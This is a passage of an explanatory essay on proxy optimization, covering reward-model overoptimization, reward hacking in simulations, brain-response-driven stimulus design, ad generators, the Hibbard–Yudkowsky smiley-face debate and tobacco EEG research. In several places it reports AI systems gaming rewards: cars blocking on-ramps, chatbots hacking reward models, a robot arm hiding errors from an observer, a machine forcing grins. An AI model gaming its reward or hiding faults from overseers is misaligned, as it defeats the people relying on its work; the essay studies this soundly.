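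Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy-tailed errors in two open reward models by scoring tens of thousands of random or model-written texts, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched directly for texts with extreme scores, but those they found scored only modestly higher and were so improbable that using them would have incurred a large penalty for very little reward. The theorem also shows only that bad solutions exist, not that training will find them. But the reassuring result for light-tailed errors assumes that errors are independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues think this assumption fails in practice. A developer can rule out the heavy-tailed case by capping the reward, but a cap doesn't help when a proxy stops tracking quality at high values, as intensity does in the toy case.

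### The reward-model experiments of 2022

The first careful measurements of how a target rises and then falls came from OpenAI. Having people rate enough answers to trace such a curve is expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a model in their place. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters defined the target. It labeled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers used most of these labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a GPT-3 family language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

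They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. With enough optimization, the proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they fitted the gold score R with these formulas:

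best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

α measures how fast the gold score rises at first, and β measures how strongly over-optimization then lowers it. For best-of-n, R peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, R returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.4 for ten answers, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000. It grows so slowly that a developer has to generate a huge number of answers to reach a large divergence. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, then used it to predict the results up to n = 60,000. It predicted them well, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards.

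Larger proxies and more training labels reduced over-optimization, although training with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons gave hardly any improvement over chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimization but over-optimized no more than a smaller one. Reinforcement learning required far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the amount of optimization done by different methods.

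Gao and colleagues also asked which of the four failures they were seeing. Regressional failure with well-behaved noise can't explain a falling gold score, for the reason given at the start. They thought extremal failure was mainly responsible. For example, a proxy trained on data in which longer answers were better might go on rewarding length after it had stopped helping. They did not expect adversarial failure, because they thought the models were too weak to manipulate the proxy on purpose. They warned that their formulas might not hold for models that could.

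These were small models by current standards, and a gold model labeled the data in place of human raters. The experiments therefore measure the gap between a proxy and the gold model, but not any gap between what human raters choose and what they want.

### What later work has added

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that overoptimization also occurs in methods that train a chatbot directly on human preferences, with no separate reward model, and that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too.

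Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the basic design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and let them choose among up to 8,192 answers. The best achievable gain grew roughly as:

√(the smaller of log M and K)

M is the number of comparisons and K is the amount of drift the developer allows. More data doesn't help when K is small. Allowing more drift when M is small doesn't help either, and it risks over-optimization, so a developer should increase K only as fast as log M. The formula also implies poor returns to data, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the maximum gain by only about 40 percent. Aouad and colleagues compare the process to choosing among draws from a bell curve using noisy feedback, which is close to the model at the start of this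 section.

Optimizing a proxy can leave the target roughly unchanged rather than lowering it. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model trained on a proxy that rewarded surface features of its answers. The proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this kind of result the weak Goodhart's law.

Gui and colleagues tested how common a decline is by having 13 reward models pick from pools of up to 32 answers on five kinds of task with checkable answers. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of answers was right at least as often as the average answer. The six exceptions all involved writing code. Accuracy clearly rose and then fell in only one combination, where it peaked with a pool of 2 answers and was 5.9 percentage points lower with 32. In three others, accuracy fell from the start,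 by 7.6 to 17.1 points. Over-optimization is therefore far from universal at this scale, but 32 answers is a small pool, and these results can't show what would happen with 10,000.

### Correlated proxies

Machine-learning researchers call proxy gaming "reward hacking". *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines it by two conditions. First, the proxy must correlate with the target across the situations that some starting behavior produces, which excludes measures that never tracked the target. Second, optimizing the proxy must leave the target lower than the starting behavior did.

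One of their examples is a simulation in which a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic among human drivers. The target is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. Under ordinary human driving, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. But when the researchers trained the cars to maximize average speed, the cars learned to block the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway then flowed freely, while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

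Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a guarantee. With everything in standard deviations:

gain in target ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Chi-squared divergence (χ²) measures how far the optimized behavior has moved from the starting behavior. It grows especially fast when the optimized behavior includes things that were very rare at the start. Picking the best of n gives a χ² of n²/(2n − 1) − 1.

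For the intense advertisements in the earlier table, where r = 0.94, the formula guarantees a gain of at least 0.90 from picking the best of ten, and the actual gain was 1.05. It does not guarantee any gain from picking the best of 1,000. For the table's other proxy, where r = 0.11, it does not guarantee a gain even from picking the better of two. Selecting on this weak proxy kept helping in the bell-curve model only because that model assumed a straight-line relationship, and a correlation alone does not rule out a curved one in which selection does harm.

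The guarantee is a reason to penalize χ² instead of KL, and to measure drift in the situations a system ends up in as well as in its individual actions. For example, a small change in each insulin dose can eventually leave a patient with dangerous glucose levels. The table gives the true reward in four simulations, where higher is better. The chatbot simulation used a larger reward model's scores as the true reward.

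| Simulation | Starting behavior | Proxy alone | Proxy with best penalty | Trained on true goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |

The penalties prevented disaster in every case and recovered most of the possible improvement in traffic and insulin dosing, but little of it in pandemic policy. But these results use the best penalty strength for each simulation, as judged by the true reward. A developer who can't measure the true reward would have to guess the strength, although the better penalties worked over a fairly wide range.

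*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) builds on the same definition and proves that, under its assumptions, optimizing a proxy repaired with feedback can't produce a worse result on the target than the starting behavior did.

### Combining several proxies

If one measure is unreliable, a firm might average several, which works well when their errors are unrelated. If ten proxies each correlate with sales at 0.11 and have independent errors, their average correlates with sales at 0.33. The highest-scoring of 1,000 advertisements would then have expected sales 1.07 standard deviations above the mean, instead of 0.36 with a single proxy.

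Bodily measures are unlikely to have independent errors, though. A siren raises skin conductance, changes the heartbeat and shows up in the EEG. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the error that remains after averaging J measures as:

variance of average error = σ² × [1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J]

Each measure has an error variance of σ², and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0.5, averaging ten measures reduces the error variance only to 0.55σ², and adding more cannot bring it below 0.5σ². That is a smaller reduction than averaging two measures with independent errors would give, and the average of the ten would correlate with sales at only about 0.15.

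Agreement among the measures doesn't rule out error either. Afrin and Shihab prove that scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share, because an answer they all overrate looks exactly like a good one. Detecting the error requires outside evidence about quality, but noise in that evidence looks just like a shared error, so they suggest using two outside checks that work in different ways.

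Experiments with reward models fit this account. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposed combining several reward models. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that this reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Models worked better together if they had differed since the earliest stage of training, before they saw any preference data, than if they differed only in the final stage. Some faults remained because every model in the group made similar mistakes.

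### Stopping early

Another remedy is to optimize less. In the toy case, a firm that stopped at ten candidates would do very well. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested a cautious stopping rule in small simulated environments and found that it prevented the decline every time. But the rule reduced the reward by an average of 10 to 44 percent, depending on the environment.

It is hard to know when to stop optimizing, because the proxy keeps rising after the target has peaked. The KL penalty doesn't solve this. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it had much the same effect as stopping early and gave no higher a gold score for the same amount of drift, though they cautioned that this could depend on their training settings. If errors are heavy-tailed, even a little drift may be too much.

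Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that doesn't require knowing which answers are right. It separates the scores into two overlapping bell curves, treats the one with the higher average as the right answers, and estimates where the wrong ones will overtake them. The method is ingenious, but it assumes that right answers score higher on average. If a proxy scores wrong answers higher on average from the start, as in three of the code-writing combinations, the rule will label the groups backwards.

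A softer version is to choose randomly among the high scorers, favoring the highest, so that one large overestimate doesn't determine the choice. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on models that control robots and found that it helped only modestly and that no single setting worked best throughout.

Over-optimization may matter most for very capable systems. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a fixed measure of outcomes will cause a catastrophe, even though random behavior would be harmless. Limiting the agent's abilities by the right amount avoids this and still produces valuable results, but the theorem doesn't give developers a practical way to find that amount.

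### Checking against outcomes

The most direct remedy is to measure the target itself on some cases and keep those measurements out of the optimization. Gui and colleagues split their data in half, used one half to set a limit on n for each combination of reward model and task, and tested the limit on the other half. In the six combinations where the top scorers were worse than average, the limit improved accuracy by about 9 percentage points compared with always taking the best of 32. Across all 65 combinations, the improvement was less than 1 point, because most didn't need a limit. An ordinary measure of how well the reward model ranked answers predicted almost as well where a limit would help. So predictive validity gives some warning of trouble, at least in short searches.

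Developers can also update the proxy with new outcomes. Gao and colleagues calculated that, under their assumptions, splitting the optimization into k rounds and training a new reward model on fresh labels before each one would raise the final gold score by β × d × log k. The fresh labels would counter extremal failure by covering the new kinds of answer, but they would not reduce regressional failure.

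Checks need a lot of data when the proxy is weak. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the 0.17 standard deviations that a firm gains by airing the best of ten advertisements, it would have to compare the sales of roughly 550 winners with those of 550 ordinary advertisements, and few firms make that many. Passing a check also doesn't show that a longer search will work, because a flaw in one candidate out of 10,000 will rarely turn up among 100. And if a firm keeps adjusting its method until it passes the check, the check becomes part of the optimization, and the firm needs new outcomes to test the method.

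Finally, the outcome used for checking may itself be a proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues left one cell of their results table empty because, with enough optimization, a chatbot could hack even the larger reward model that they used as the true reward. Checking against sales would probably catch the siren, but not purchases that people regret.

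## Machines that optimize against bodily responses

An editor who tests a commercial on volunteers, recuts it and tests it again is already running a closed loop, although a slow and expensive one. A machine can run the same loop without an editor:

1. Generate some stimuli, such as images or sentences.
2. Measure how a brain or body responds to them, or use a model to predict the response.
3. Change the stimuli in ways that should raise the response.
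4. Return to step 2, and stop when the response levels off or time runs out.

The third step can work in two ways. An evolutionary search keeps the stimuli that scored highest, then mixes and slightly alters them to make the next batch. It needs only the scores, so it can use live recordings. Gradient ascent needs a model of the response. If f(x) is the predicted response to an image x, the program repeatedly computes:

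new x = x + step size × gradient of f at x

The gradient gives, for each pixel, how much the predicted response would rise if that pixel were slightly brighter. One step therefore adjusts the entire image, whereas testing ten cuts only shows which of the ten is best.

An encoding model predicts brain activity from what a person sees, hears or reads. With a good one, the loop can run for thousands of steps without anyone in a scanner. But the program will then find whatever the model scores highly, and some of those high scores may be mistakes.

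### Driving brain activity past its usual range

In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network* (2019), Carlos Ponce, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues used the responses of live brain cells to optimize images. They recorded from macaques' inferotemporal cortex, where many cells respond to objects such as faces. A neural network turned lists of numbers into images, which began as formless gray textures. An evolutionary search then bred new lists from the ones whose images had made a cell fire most. The images gradually acquired shapes and colors. Some came to resemble animals or people the monkeys knew, and others resembled nothing in particular. The cells usually fired more for the evolved images than for the comparison photographs.

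In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis* (2019), Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo recorded how sites in V4, a middle stage of the visual system, responded as macaques looked at hundreds of naturalistic images. They fitted an encoding model to these recordings, used gradient ascent to design images that increased the model's predicted response at particular sites, and showed the new images to the monkeys. The designed images typically drove a site about 40 percent above its strongest response to any of the naturalistic ones.

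The model was fitted to ordinary images and could easily have failed outside their range, but it mostly didn't. Extremal failure is therefore not inevitable, at least up to 40 percent beyond that range. The experiment was an easy case in one respect, because the researchers wanted only neural firing from the images, so the proxy and the target were the same.

The effects in people have been less dramatic. For *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images or synthetically generated images* (2023), Zijin Gu, Amy Kuceyeski and colleagues scanned people as they looked at pictures that an encoding model had picked or helped to create. Pictures with the highest predicted responses evoked more activity than pictures with average predicted responses, and the difference was larger in regions that the model predicted more accurately. But the top synthetic pictures evoked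 more activity than the top natural ones in only two regions, one that responds to faces and one that responds to bodies. In a second experiment, pictures designed with a model of a person's own brain evoked more activity in that person than pictures designed for other people.

Greta Tuckute, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues did something similar with sentences in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (2024). They scanned five people reading 1,000 sentences, then built a model on top of GPT-2, an early language model, to predict how strongly the brain's language regions would respond to a sentence. They used these predictions to score about 1.8 million existing sentences and showed new volunteers the ones with the highest and lowest scores. The high-scoring sentences evoked responses 86 percent above those to ordinary sentences, and the low-scoring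 sentences evoked responses 98 percent below.

The brain's language regions responded most strongly to sentences with odd grammar or surprising meanings. One high-scoring sentence was "Buy sell signals remains a particular." Slogans written to maximize this response would be hard to understand.

None of the four experiments tested whether people liked the winning stimuli. Tuckute and colleagues asked other people to rate the sentences on features such as how pleasant their content was, but did so to explain the brain responses. All four experiments studied regions that process images or language, not the ventral striatum. They show that machines can find stimuli that excite a chosen part of the brain unusually strongly, but not whether those stimuli would sell products.

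### Models in place of scanners

Bashivan and colleagues had to record from their monkeys before they could design images for them, but newer encoding models can make predictions about people who have never been scanned. At Meta, d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues built *TRIBE* (2025), which combines existing AI models of text, sound and video into one that predicts fMRI activity as people watch videos. It won the 2025 Algonauts competition, in which 263 teams tried to predict brain responses to films. According to *Insights from the Algonauts 2025 Winners* (2025), TRIBE's predictions for unfamiliar kinds of film had an average correlation of about 0.21 with the recorded activity, and the sixth-placed team reached 0.20. Scans are noisy, so even a perfect model would score well below 1.

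Its successor, TRIBE v2, appeared in May 2026. In *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026) assembled more than 1,000 hours of scans from 720 people. They trained the main model on only 25 of these people, most of whom had spent many hours in a scanner, and kept the other 695 for testing. For one group of 176 people watching film clips, the model's predictions correlated at nearly 0.4 with the group's average response. That was about twice the correlation for a typical member's own scan, because one person's scan is so noisy. A firm that wants to know the average viewer's response might therefore learn more from downloadable software than from scanning one volunteer.

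The model has two weaknesses that matter for marketing. Its predictions were only a third to a half as accurate for deep brain structures, which include the ventral striatum, as for the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Its predictions also depend only on the stimulus. According to *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?* (2026), TRIBE v2 has no straightforward way to include a question that the viewer is trying to answer. The model would therefore predict the same response to a car commercial for someone choosing a new car and someone waiting for the film to resume.

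Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*, tested whether TRIBE's predictions can forecast behavior. They ran it on the first minute of 48 YouTube videos and reduced the predicted activity in each second to one number:

strength = √(average of the squared predicted responses across the cortex)

They then compared this with YouTube's record of which moments viewers replayed most. People tend to replay openings, whatever the content, so the researchers removed the general trend over time from both series. The remaining correlation averaged 0.058, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.15. The loudness of the soundtrack had a similar correlation, at 0.040. The predictions were no better at ranking the videos, correlating at −0.09 with views and −0.14 with likes. Looking only at cortical regions associated with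 value didn't help.

Sahu and Pandey also trained a second model to predict replays from the full pattern of predicted brain activity. It learned the shape that most replay curves share, which made the method seem successful at first. Its predictions reached a correlation of 0.47 on videos it had not seen, but the average replay curve of the other videos, with no brain predictions, also reached 0.47. When the researchers removed the shared shape more thoroughly, the correlation fell to 0.14, and the predictions for each video fitted other videos' replay curves just as well as its own.

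Sahu and Pandey suggest that TRIBE fails because it predicts an average person's response and so loses the variation needed to forecast behavior. That seems to conflict with the theory of Genevsky and colleagues, in which the shared part of people's responses forecasts markets. A more likely explanation seems to be that the version they used covers only the cortex and so omits the ventral striatum. The test was also demanding. Most neuroforecasting studies try to predict which song or film will succeed, not which second of it people will replay. In the comparison between whole videos, all 48 already had at least 80,000 views, which makes differences in popularity harder to predict. Still, this evidence does not justify paying for such a score as a measure of engagement.

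Even a model that forecasts badly can serve as a target for optimization. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, used gradient ascent to design still images for seven regions of the visual system. They maximized:

score = predicted response in the chosen region − average predicted response elsewhere − a small penalty on the strength of the image's patterns

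The search subtracted the response in other regions because images optimized without that term tended to excite many regions at once. Each search took 3,000 steps on a single consumer graphics card. The images for the region that responds to faces contained eyes, noses and mouths, although nobody had told the program to draw a face. One had a predicted response of 0.343, about four times the 0.080 for a portrait photograph.

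The ratio comes from one photograph, and others might have scored higher. The optimized image showed a face overlaid with a fine pink and teal texture that raised the score without making the face any more facelike. Bladon and Bent call this part of the response adversarial. A black-and-white version with less of the texture scored almost as high, at 0.339, so the texture accounted for only a small part of the advantage.

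The researchers did not scan anyone looking at these images, so the fourfold gain has been shown only in the model. The experiments on monkeys make it plausible that some of it would appear in a real brain. However, *Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation* (2026) notes that still images are far outside the model's training data, which consisted of video, sound and text. We should therefore expect the model's largest errors on still images. An advertiser using such a model to design commercials would have to test the results on people, which neither this study nor the one by Sahu and Pandey did.

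### An ad generator trained on ratings

Mark Heitmann, Tijmen Jansen, Martin Reisenbichler and David Schweidel used survey answers instead of brain measurements. *Can AI Design a Better Ad?* (Miller, 2026) describes their work, which was published in the *Journal of Marketing*. The researchers removed the text from online banner ads for cars and had people rate each ad from 1 to 7 for attention, interest, desire and activation, meaning readiness to act. They then used the highest-rated ads to continue training Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written descriptions. Finally, they had it make ads for the Polestar 3, a car too new to be in the standard program's training data.

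The generated ads averaged 4.55 on the four measures, against 3.79 for real ads, and 47 of the 50 generated ads scored above the real ads' average. Attractiveness alone doesn't explain the difference, because even the conventional ads that software rated most attractive scored lower than the generated ones. The best human-made ad scored above the average generated ad but slightly below the best one.

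These ratings show that the proxy rose. The activation score, for example, was based on how much people agreed with a statement about considering buying the car, so it measures intention rather than purchases. Removing the text may also have put the human designers at a disadvantage, because they would have composed their images to go with it.

The generator did worse when a product needed to stand out through surprise, probably because it learned to imitate what the best-rated ads have in common, and a surprising ad has to depart from that. Imitation also limits how far the generator can go wrong. The researchers trained it on selected good examples rather than pushing the predicted rating as high as it would go. This is much weaker optimization than 3,000 steps of gradient ascent or training chatbots on ratings.

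Clicks are closer to what an advertiser wants. The *Marketing Science* paper *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence to Create Visual Content in Digital Advertising* describes a system that combined an image generator with two predictive models to find images that would perform well and be acceptable to the brand. The system chose which images to get feedback on next so that it learned as much as possible at low cost. In a live campaign for an outdoor activities company, its images had a higher average click rate than a professional designer's, and their click rates varied less. They also outperformed images from an AI model that optimized only for beauty, which suggests that the choice of proxy mattered, not just the use of AI.

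Several other studies compared clicks on AI-made and human-made ads without tuning the generator on ratings. In a test by Hartmann, Exner and Domdey (2025) with more than 173,000 ad impressions, AI-made banners got up to 50 percent more clicks than a human-made image. NYU Stern reports a gain of up to 19 percent for ads made entirely by AI. Both figures are maximums, so luck probably accounts for part of them. Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, in *AI in disguise*, analyzed more than 16 billion impressions and found that AI-made ads did better only if they didn't look AI-made. In a test by Syracuse University and Ipsos, covered in MediaPost's *Human Ads Beat AI, But Not By Much* (2026), the human ads narrowly won. Generators can clearly make competitive ads, but most of this evidence is about the quality of the generator rather than about optimizing a measure of people's responses.

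*AI marketing needs customer evidence and human judgement, researchers say* (Salvador, 2026) describes a method that uses the results of a company's earlier campaigns to predict how customers will respond to new AI-written messages. It flags messages that are too unlike the earlier ones for its predictions to be reliable, so that the company can test them on customers directly. The researchers applied the method to 3.3 million observations from 34 email campaigns. It predicted new data better than standard approaches and also performed better in real use.

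Flagging unusual messages for a real test is a more practical response to extremal failure than penalizing novelty. A penalty would push the generator back toward familiar ads, even when the product needs a surprising one. A test gives the unusual message a chance to succeed and adds to the model's limited data on that kind of message. However, the flag won't catch a familiar-looking message with a familiar flaw, such as a subject line that gets people to open the email and then annoys them.

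### Bodily signals as a reward

In all these loops, the optimization changes an image or chooses a sentence, but reinforcement learning can change the machine's own behavior, using a bodily signal as the reward.

In an early experiment, *Learning via Social Awareness* (2018), Natasha Jaques and colleagues recorded the facial expressions of a small group of people as they looked at sketches by a program that draws simple objects. They trained a model to predict which sketches would produce positive expressions, then adjusted the program to draw more of those. (The method optimized the program's inputs and was not strictly reinforcement learning.) In separate evaluations, people rated the new sketches higher and also showed more positive expressions when looking at them. This is one of the few experiments to measure both the bodily signal and what people said they liked. The two rose together,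 but the program could draw only simple sketches, which left it few ways to get smiles without drawing something people liked.

Brain signals may reveal disapproval that doesn't show on a person's face. When people see a machine make a mistake, their EEG shows a response called an error-related potential. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) used this response to train a simulated robot arm to pick up a can and put it down elsewhere without hitting the objects around it. A decoder estimated the probability, p, that a stretch of EEG contained the error response, and the arm received a reward of 1 − p. The researchers added this to a basic reward for finishing the task and a penalty for collisions.

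They compared the result with the basic reward alone and with a version that added hand-designed guidance toward an ideal path. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Stage of training | Basic reward only | With EEG reward | With hand-designed guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 50,000 steps | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Next 50,000 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Last 50,000 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.54 |

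The EEG reward raised the success rate from near zero to 0.39. Kim and colleagues describe this as comparable to the hand-designed guidance, which is generous since that guidance reached 0.54, although results varied widely between runs.

This worked even though the decoder was right only 70 to 90 percent of the time for most people, because random errors average out. Suppose the decoder gives a reward of 1 when it detects no error and 0 when it detects one, and is right 80 percent of the time in both cases. A good action then earns 0.8 on average and a bad one 0.2, so after enough attempts the arm will learn to prefer the good action. Averaging doesn't remove consistent mistakes, such as missing a type of error that observers never notice.

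The experiment couldn't have revealed much about such mistakes, because no one was watching the arm. The researchers replayed EEG recordings from 12 people who had watched a real robot in an earlier study. The arm's behavior could at most affect which recording was played next, so the arm couldn't learn movements that fool an observer. With a live observer, it might learn to make its mistakes behind the cereal box, where the person can't see them.

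Training also ended too early for over-optimization to show. It stopped after 150 attempts of 1,000 steps each, while the success rate was still climbing. The collision penalty and the reward for success would have discouraged gaming, since both are closer to the target than the EEG is.

A related project has yet to reach the training stage. Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, used functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), in which a headband shines infrared light through the forehead to detect changes in blood flow. They recruited 25 people to watch or control a simulated robot, a lunar lander and the game Flappy Bird, and trained classifiers to tell from the recordings how well the machine or player was doing. The classifiers scored 67 percent when distinguishing good performance from poor, where guessing would give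 50, and 46 percent with three levels of performance, where guessing would give 33. (The score, called F1, counts both missed cases and false alarms.)

When the classifiers were tested on people whose data was not used in training, the scores dropped to between 44 and 54 percent for two levels and between 26 and 33 percent for three, which is about as good as guessing or worse. Retraining with a fifth of the new person's data raised the two-level score to between 52 and 57 percent. The researchers attribute the drop to differences in brains and recordings from person to person. It may also be due to the kind of data leakage that spoiled the hit-song study. The researchers cut the recordings into overlapping windows of about five to seven seconds, starting a new one every second or two. If they divided the windows at random, many test windows would have had near-copies in the training data.

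Either way, a machine would learn very slowly from a reward this close to guesswork, and Santaniello and colleagues did not train one on it. An earlier paper from the group, *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues, 2025), lists live training as future work.

Gaze has the most direct connection to chatbots. In *Seeing Eye to AI* (2024), Ángela López-Cardona and colleagues gave reward models each answer along with a prediction of how people's eyes would move across it. This made the models better at predicting which of two answers people had preferred in standard datasets. But software generated the gaze predictions from the text, so they contained no new observations of the people who had made those choices. The researchers later recorded real eye movements from 24 people as they read and compared chatbot answers.

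Gaze data improved the reward model's predictions, but *Seeing Eye to AI* didn't train a chatbot against the improved model, which is when gaming would appear. People look longer at sentences that interest them, but also at sentences that are hard to read. A chatbot rewarded for longer looks could easily learn to write sentences like the ones that excited the brain's language regions.

### The smiling faces

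Before any of these experiments, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed using human expressions to train very powerful machines. In *Super-Intelligent Machines* (2001), he sought to prevent future machines from pursuing goals that conflict with human welfare. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then wire that ability permanently into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that these machines would be "positively reinforced when we are happy and negatively reinforced when we are unhappy".

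Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who cofounded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) that this reward could have terrible results. While a machine rewarded for recognizing smiles is weak, it can get more smiles only by pleasing people. Once it can rearrange matter on a large scale, it might get more reward by filling the world with "tiny molecular smiley-faces". A microscopic picture of a smile requires almost nothing, whereas a real smile requires a living person with food and somewhere to live, so if both count equally, the machine gets far more reward from the pictures.

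Hibbard replied that this assumed an absurdly bad version of his plan. He argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligent machine, they could also build a recognizer more accurate than any human, which would not mistake tiny pictures for people. He wrote that Yudkowsky should not imagine a machine that fails at "discriminations that are trivial to current humans".

Yudkowsky answered in *Magical Categories* (2008) that the problem is what the recognizer learns from its examples. If engineers train it on photographs of smiling and frowning people, many rules will fit all the photographs. Some rules count a tiny picture of a smile as a smile and others don't, and the photographs don't determine which rule the recognizer learns. People find the distinction obvious because they already care about the person smiling.

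Experiments since then give Yudkowsky's argument some support. Using only an ordinary search and a model that predicts responses to natural video fairly well, Bladon and Bent's program found a synthetic image that scored about four times as high as a photograph of a real face. Nobody would mistake the image for a person, so it is a small-scale example of a recognizer rating something strange above the real thing.

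But Hibbard's plan depended on a much better recognizer, and today's models don't show what one would do. Engineers could also add tiny smiley faces, labeled as worthless, to the training examples, but that would fix only this flaw. The machine in Yudkowsky's story is searching for flaws that nobody has thought of, with far more optimization pressure than any advertiser can apply. Engineers would have to find each one before the machine became too powerful to correct. Hibbard's choice to wire the recognizer in permanently makes this harder, because it rules out retraining the recognizer on strange cases as they appear.

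A machine could game even a perfect recognizer of human smiles, one that tiny pictures would not fool. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a machine with the goal of making us smile could paralyze our facial muscles into permanent grins. These would be real human smiles. Hibbard could answer that his machine was supposed to recognize happiness, not smiles, and would also listen to voices and watch how people move. Each extra signal would make happiness harder to fake. But these are all outward signs, and a sufficiently capable machine could produce them by acting directly on the body, much as electrical stimulation made Berridge's rats eat greedily without enjoying the food more.

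Hibbard later changed his approach. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), he proposed that a machine should first build a model of the world from its observations, and that its goals should refer to the world as the model describes it. Such a machine has less reason to feed its own sensors false evidence of happy people, because its model would not include those people. Its designers would still have to specify which facts about real people count as well-being.

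## Food, gambling, cigarettes and feeds tuned for response

Most of the experiments described so far were short, and few followed participants afterwards. Companies, however, spent years adjusting cigarettes, packaged food, slot machines and social media feeds to customers' responses, and researchers have studied what happened to the customers.

| Product | Proxy | Kind of signal | What companies varied |
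|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | Brain response to smoking | Bodily | Nicotine dose, smoke chemistry, flavorings |
| Packaged food | Liking ratings, repeat purchases | Stated and behavioral | Sweetness, salt, fat, texture |
| Slot machines | Time spent playing | Behavioral | Speed, pattern of wins, sounds |
| Feeds | Clicks, replies, viewing time | Behavioral | Which posts appear, and in what order |

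### Cigarettes

Tobacco companies took up EEG because they distrusted what people told them, the same reason neuromarketers later gave. In a 1983 report, Philip Morris complained that smoking panels gave biased answers and proposed brain recordings as an objective alternative. In *Human electroencephalography and the tobacco industry* (2010), Panzano, Ferris Wayne and colleagues reviewed about 140 internal documents from Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds and British American Tobacco, dated 1972 to 2002.

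Many of the studies used evoked potentials. To measure these, researchers show a smoker a brief visual stimulus many times and average the EEG responses, which produces a wave with a regular series of peaks. Nicotine makes the first peak arrive sooner. Philip Morris pooled data from 28 people and found that this effect grew fastest up to about 0.4 milligrams of nicotine per cigarette and stopped growing at about 1.4. In a study of 20 people, a cigarette with 0.12 milligrams had the same effect as one with no nicotine, while cigarettes with 0.21 or more had a measurable effect. The company's researchers suggested that cigarettes above this threshold might keep people smoking and the weakest one might help them quit.

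The brain response depended on the tobacco's chemistry as well as the nicotine dose. When the researchers sprayed nicotine onto tobacco as a salt (nicotine citrate), the response was about half as large as when they used the more alkaline base form. Adding calcium hydroxide, which makes tobacco more alkaline, strengthened the response without increasing the nicotine in the smoke. The company's scientists concluded that it might be possible to "optimise electrophysiological and subjective responses" by changing the tobacco's acidity. In other studies, one part of the wave was larger the more smokers liked a cigarette.

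It is much less clear that any of this changed what people smoked. The most practical use in the review was to judge which alternative sources of menthol were most like the one Philip Morris already had. A 1998 proposal would have compared cigarettes like Marlboro Lights with and without added ammonia, but Panzano and colleagues could not find the results. Philip Morris had been using ammonia compounds in Marlboro since the 1960s, so EEG can't have been the original reason for adding them. The review shows that companies wanted to design cigarettes around a brain response, but it gives no example of a cigarette on sale that they redesigned because of one.

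The evidence that smoking kills people is about as strong as causal evidence in medicine gets, but there is little evidence that EEG research added to the deaths. The brain's response to nicotine is probably a better proxy for sales than anything in advertising research, because it reflects a drug effect that brings customers back. If a company had strengthened this response, its sales might well have risen too, and its customers would have been harmed. In a 2015 American survey, about two-thirds of adult smokers said they wanted to quit.

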